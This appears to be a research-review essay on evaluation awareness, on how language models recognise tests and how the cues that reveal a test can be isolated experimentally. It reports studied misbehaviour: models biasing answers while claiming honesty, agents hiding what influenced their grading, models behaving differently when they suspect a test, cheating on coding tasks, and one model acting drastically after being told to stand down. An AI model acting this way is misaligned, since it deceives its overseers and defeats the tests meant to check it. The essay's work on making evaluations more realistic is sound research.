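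Newer models can also deny an influence. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. The researchers then switched the sides. In one run, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was at most 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning started at 54 million and moved down in steps to 36 million, while repeatedly calling the estimate honest. A Qwen model's reasoning openly aimed for the side that helped the good cause.

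Betley and colleagues found a similar problem when coding agents graded a file of answers. The agents gave higher scores to answers labeled as coming from more capable models, although one model had written them all, and mostly did not disclose the labels' influence. For many of the agents' models, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, so the agents may sometimes have acknowledged the influence in the full version.

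A model can also make the opposite error and cite a cue that has no effect on its decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' race, but in some loan decisions it described demographic details as irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues' search can't measure how often cited cues actually affect decisions, because it drops most openly cited cues before testing them. In admissions, this step removed between 62 and 69 of the 79 remaining candidate cues for each model. An auditor who wants to know everything that influences a decision should test those cues as well.

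## An example: which cues make a model take a prompt for a test

Many language models can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, its test results are misleading, so evaluators want to know which cues reveal a test. The classifier is either the model itself or a second model acting as judge, and its output is a label, "test" or "real use". Many studies measure a different output, such as how often the model refuses a request, but a model may refuse a dangerous request without suspecting a test.

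Comparing existing tests with existing conversations reveals little about which cues matter, because the two groups differ in nearly every way. In *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, Jonnalagadda (2026) gave six models prompts that Apollo Research, a safety organization, had labeled as tests or real use. The models refused the test prompts 7.5 to 13.0 percentage points more often. But about half of the test prompts dealt with alignment, so the models may have reacted to the subject.

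Format is another confounder. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations (a probe) to separate exam questions from chat messages. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote real chat messages as exam questions, the probe labeled 94.5% of them as tests. Giving the messages a formal tone without the exam format had almost no effect. When the training data included tests and real messages in both formats, the error fell to 7.2%. That drop may overstate what the probe learned about tests, because all the real messages in exam format were DeepSeek rewrites and all the conversational tests came from one collection of dialogues. The probe could have learned to recognize those sources.

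*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same prompts to test open models' own judgments. The best model had an AUC of 0.622, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.714 for the best model on ordinary transcripts.

Three designs reduce these differences to varying degrees.

| Design | Held fixed | Still differs | What a difference in output shows |
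|---|---|---|---|
| Add a sentence to a prompt | The rest of the prompt | Everything the sentence says or implies | The effect of that sentence |
| Rewrite a test to resemble real use | The task, if the rewriter preserves it | Format and wording, and often more | The effect of the whole rewrite |
| Write an artificial version of a real query from a summary | Whatever the summary mentions | All other details, including the writer's habits | That some of these details matter |

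### Adding one sentence

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, put one of four notices, or none, before 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests. They tested four open models in English and five Indian languages. The table shows the percentage-point change in the refusal rate compared with no notice, averaged over models and languages.

| Notice | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
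|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged for service quality and product improvement | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Responses are logged, and a safety team reviews them | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A machine-style tag that names a safety test | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| This is a formal safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The models refused about 75% of the harmful requests without a notice and about 89% with the last notice, which cut compliance by more than half.

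The request is identical in every version, which rules out topic and format as explanations, but the notices differ in several ways. The one that announces an evaluation adds that "unsafe responses are recorded as safety failures", which indicates what the evaluators want. That statement alone could make a model refuse more often, even if being tested had no effect on it. The two logging notices are more alike, and the one about the safety team raised refusals by 4.6 points more than the other. However, only one of them mentions safety and usage policies, so the suggestion of a test is not the only difference between them. Adding the same reminder of the rules to a notice about ordinary use would help to separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of suggesting a test.

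The choice of baseline also matters. Nayan and colleagues added different framings to 200 harmful requests and ran them on 35 open models. Average compliance was 18.0% with the original requests. It fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt said that the situation was real. If models refused more only because they believed they were in a test, telling them that the situation was real should have raised compliance. Perhaps any sentence that raises the stakes makes these models more cautious. An evaluator should therefore compare "this is a test" both with "this is not a test" and with no added statement.

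In their experiment with bets for good and bad causes, Betley and colleagues told some models that the prompt was part of an evaluation "designed to test your behavior". The models then mentioned being tested more often, and the bias in their estimates shrank greatly. Because the notice does not hint at the right answer, the result is better evidence that announcing a test can change behavior, although a model might also take the notice as a request to be careful.

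### One notice, three clauses

Testing a notice's claims separately can show which one matters. Jonnalagadda's study used a notice with three claims: that this is an evaluation, that safety researchers will review the response, and that someone will compare the response with behavior in deployment. Six models received alignment test prompts with the whole notice, with each claim alone, or with a neutral instruction. The study collected 32,170 responses across all its experiments.

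The whole notice had a detectable effect on two of the six models. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 6.7 points less often, and a Qwen3 model refused 5.4 points more often. No single claim had a significant effect on any model after correction for multiple testing (18 effects, three per model). For Opus and Qwen3, the effects of the three claims added up to −7.7 and +5.1 points respectively, roughly the effect of the whole notice.

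The experiment was too small to show that no single claim matters. If the three claims contributed equally to the effect on Opus, each would lower refusals by about 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the whole notice extended 3.7 points in either direction, so an effect of 2.2 points would usually go undetected. The evidence that the effects add up is also weak. For Opus, the gap between the whole notice's effect and the sum of the claims' separate effects could be anywhere from −4.7 to 7.1 points, so an interaction could be as large as the whole effect.

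The neutral version also has an off-target difference, because it includes the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" and the versions with a notice do not. Any effect of dropping that sentence counts once in the result for the whole notice and three times in the sum. Removing one claim at a time from the whole notice would avoid this problem and show whether any claim is necessary.

Jonnalagadda also checked whether the models' written reasoning could replace such experiments. In a first sample, the notice raised Qwen3's refusals by 22 points more on prompts where it also made the model start mentioning a test than on other prompts. In a preplanned replication with new prompts, the difference was −1.7 points, with an interval from −17.5 to 13.9. An evaluator therefore can't rely on mentions of tests in the reasoning to find the responses that a notice changed.

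All these experiments measure reactions to an explicit statement. Most tests contain no such statement, so a strong reaction to one does not show which cues let a model recognize an ordinary test.

### Rewriting a test to resemble real use

Editing the test itself comes closer to answering that question. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, started with 371 role-play prompts that were not meant to be realistic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven conversational versions of each, and a probe selected the one that looked most like real use. The share of deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points on average across six models. The researchers conclude that models are more prone to deception when they perceive a test.

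Their examples suggest a simpler explanation. One original prompt casts the model as an employee who wants to spread rumors about a rival named Emily, and a colleague asks whether Emily has been missing deadlines. In the rewrite, a user competing with Emily asks the model what to say to the colleague. The original tells the model to play a liar, so a deceptive answer follows the instructions. The rewrite asks for advice, so the model can decline or recommend honesty without stepping out of a role. In another example, about an employee who missed a deadline, Claude invented an excuse when given the original prompt but advised taking responsibility when given the rewrite, which the judge counted as honest.

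The probe's scores also make the researchers' explanation doubtful. Only 26.4% of the chosen versions passed its threshold for real use, up from 14.8% of the originals, yet behavior changed a great deal. In a control, random changes to the sentences left the share at 15.1%, which confirms that the selected rewrites affected the probe's scores. But the control can't separate the effect of realism on deception from that of the new role. Conversational prompts that keep the role-play, and test-like prompts that ask for advice, could separate the two.

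Selecting rewrites with a probe has a further drawback if the probe mainly responds to format, as Devbunova found for probes with the usual training. The selection will then favor changes in format over other changes that might make a prompt more realistic.

Even a neutral paraphrase can change the label. Nayan and colleagues paraphrased questions from a dataset that tests whether models can distinguish evaluation from deployment, with a judge picking the best of three neutral paraphrases. Accuracy fell significantly in 13 of 36 models and rose in some others. Edits to a suspected cue therefore need a paraphrase baseline here too. The relevant cues may also vary with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models rely less on format.

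### Writing an artificial version of a real query

The remaining design looks for the off-target differences that are a nuisance in most matched pairs. A model summarizes a real query, and a writer who sees only the summary produces an artificial query to match. If a judge can still tell the two queries apart, the judge must be relying on something the summary left out.

The summary determines what stays fixed. *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, gives an example from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A user preparing a lesson plan asked for discussion questions in Tagalog about the "padrino system". In the summary, this became discussion questions for a lesson plan "in a non-English language about a culturally-specific topic". A writer could follow that summary and ask for questions in Polish about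 Easter customs. A more detailed summary would keep the language and topic the same, but if it quoted the user's wording, it would also remove some of the differences the evaluator wants to find.

The remaining differences include the writer's habits. In the same study, several models wrote queries from the same summaries, and a Claude Opus 4.5 judge saw each query beside a real one and had to pick the real one. Claude Haiku 4.5, a chat model, seldom fooled the judge. Models trained on pairs of summaries and real queries fooled it much more often. Since all the models worked from the same summaries, much of what distinguished Haiku's queries from real ones must have come from how Haiku writes.

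Whether this is a problem depends on which tests the evaluator is asking about. If Haiku writes the evaluator's tests, its habits are among the cues that give those tests away. To find cues that tests share more generally, the evaluator needs several writers, including people. Having the same model rewrite the real query would remove many of the differences caused by its habits, but it would also erase the typos and abrupt phrasing that may distinguish real users.

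Starting from real queries also solves part of the overlap problem, because every artificial query has a real counterpart. The results therefore apply to tests that resemble ordinary requests, but they provide little evidence about tests in which the text reveals that the model's operators are about to shut it down, because such tests may have no counterpart in real use.

A difference between the two queries is only a candidate cue until someone varies it separately. The same study gave an automated auditor, a model that plays the user in a test, a tool for writing more realistic queries. This raised the share of opening messages that a judge labeled as real from 23% to 47%, but whole conversations became no more convincing. The judge's reasoning often cited the harmful subject or a story that unfolded too neatly. When the judge mistook a real conversation for the test, it still cited harmful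 subjects but rarely a neat story. The neat story is therefore the better candidate for a feature that distinguishes these tests from real conversations. Adding digressions to the same conversations would test whether the neatness affects the judge's label.

### The realism win rate

These percentages are realism win rates, the share of pairs in which a judge picks the test as the more realistic of two transcripts. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, the rate would be 50%.

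Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured this rate for coding tests that an auditor model simulates. When they gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, the rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. This is good evidence that the invented environment had contained cues, but it doesn't identify them. The tested model cheated on the coding tasks about as often as before, so recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves in it.

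The rate depends on which real transcripts the judge sees. Kissane and colleagues also compared real transcripts with each other, and their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to mistake the harmful ones for tests. An evaluator who pairs harmful tests with routine coding sessions may therefore learn only that the judge reacts to harmful requests. Pairing tests with real transcripts whose requests are equally harmful would make other cues easier to find.

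Menon also found that the order of the two transcripts affects which one a judge picks as more realistic. In experiments from March and April 2026, Sonnet 4.5 picked the test 30 to 43 percentage points more often when the test came second. For Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. The experiments used only ten tests and ten real transcripts, but the effect appeared in both kinds of test and with both judges.

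Showing each order equally often balances this bias but doesn't remove its effect on the rates. If a judge identifies the test in 60% of pairs and calls the second transcript real in the other 40%, the test is called real 40% of the time when it comes second and never when it comes first, for a balanced rate of 20%. By this reasoning, guessing by position could account for 15 to 22 percentage points of Sonnet's balanced rates, which were between 28% and 45%, and for most of Opus's rates of 4.4% to 7%.

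Menon also had the judges rate each transcript separately, from 0 to 10. No test got a higher average score than any real transcript, which would imply a win rate of 0%. Separate ratings are closer to a model's normal situation, since it sees one conversation at a time. But Kissane and colleagues found that a judge sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests. It seems better to report both measures, with the order balanced, than to choose one.

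Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) use the tested model as its own judge in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They note that asking a model to sort transcripts probably gives something close to an upper limit on its awareness of being tested, because in normal use nobody tells it that one of two transcripts is a test. Counting its spontaneous remarks about this gives a lower limit.

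They had the auditor revise each of its actions using the tested model's comments on what looked artificial. The win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. It stayed low for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, though it rose from 2% to 7% and from 1% to 6%, respectively. Some of the revised tests strayed from their original purpose, an off-target change, but the gains remained in the tests that kept to it.

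Concerning behavior increased in three of the models and decreased in GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behavior in the original tests was drastic action, such as emailing a regulator, after it found evidence of wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and had nobody to turn to. The more realistic tests no longer put it in that position, so the decrease does not mean that GPT-5.5 behaved better because it believed the situation was real.
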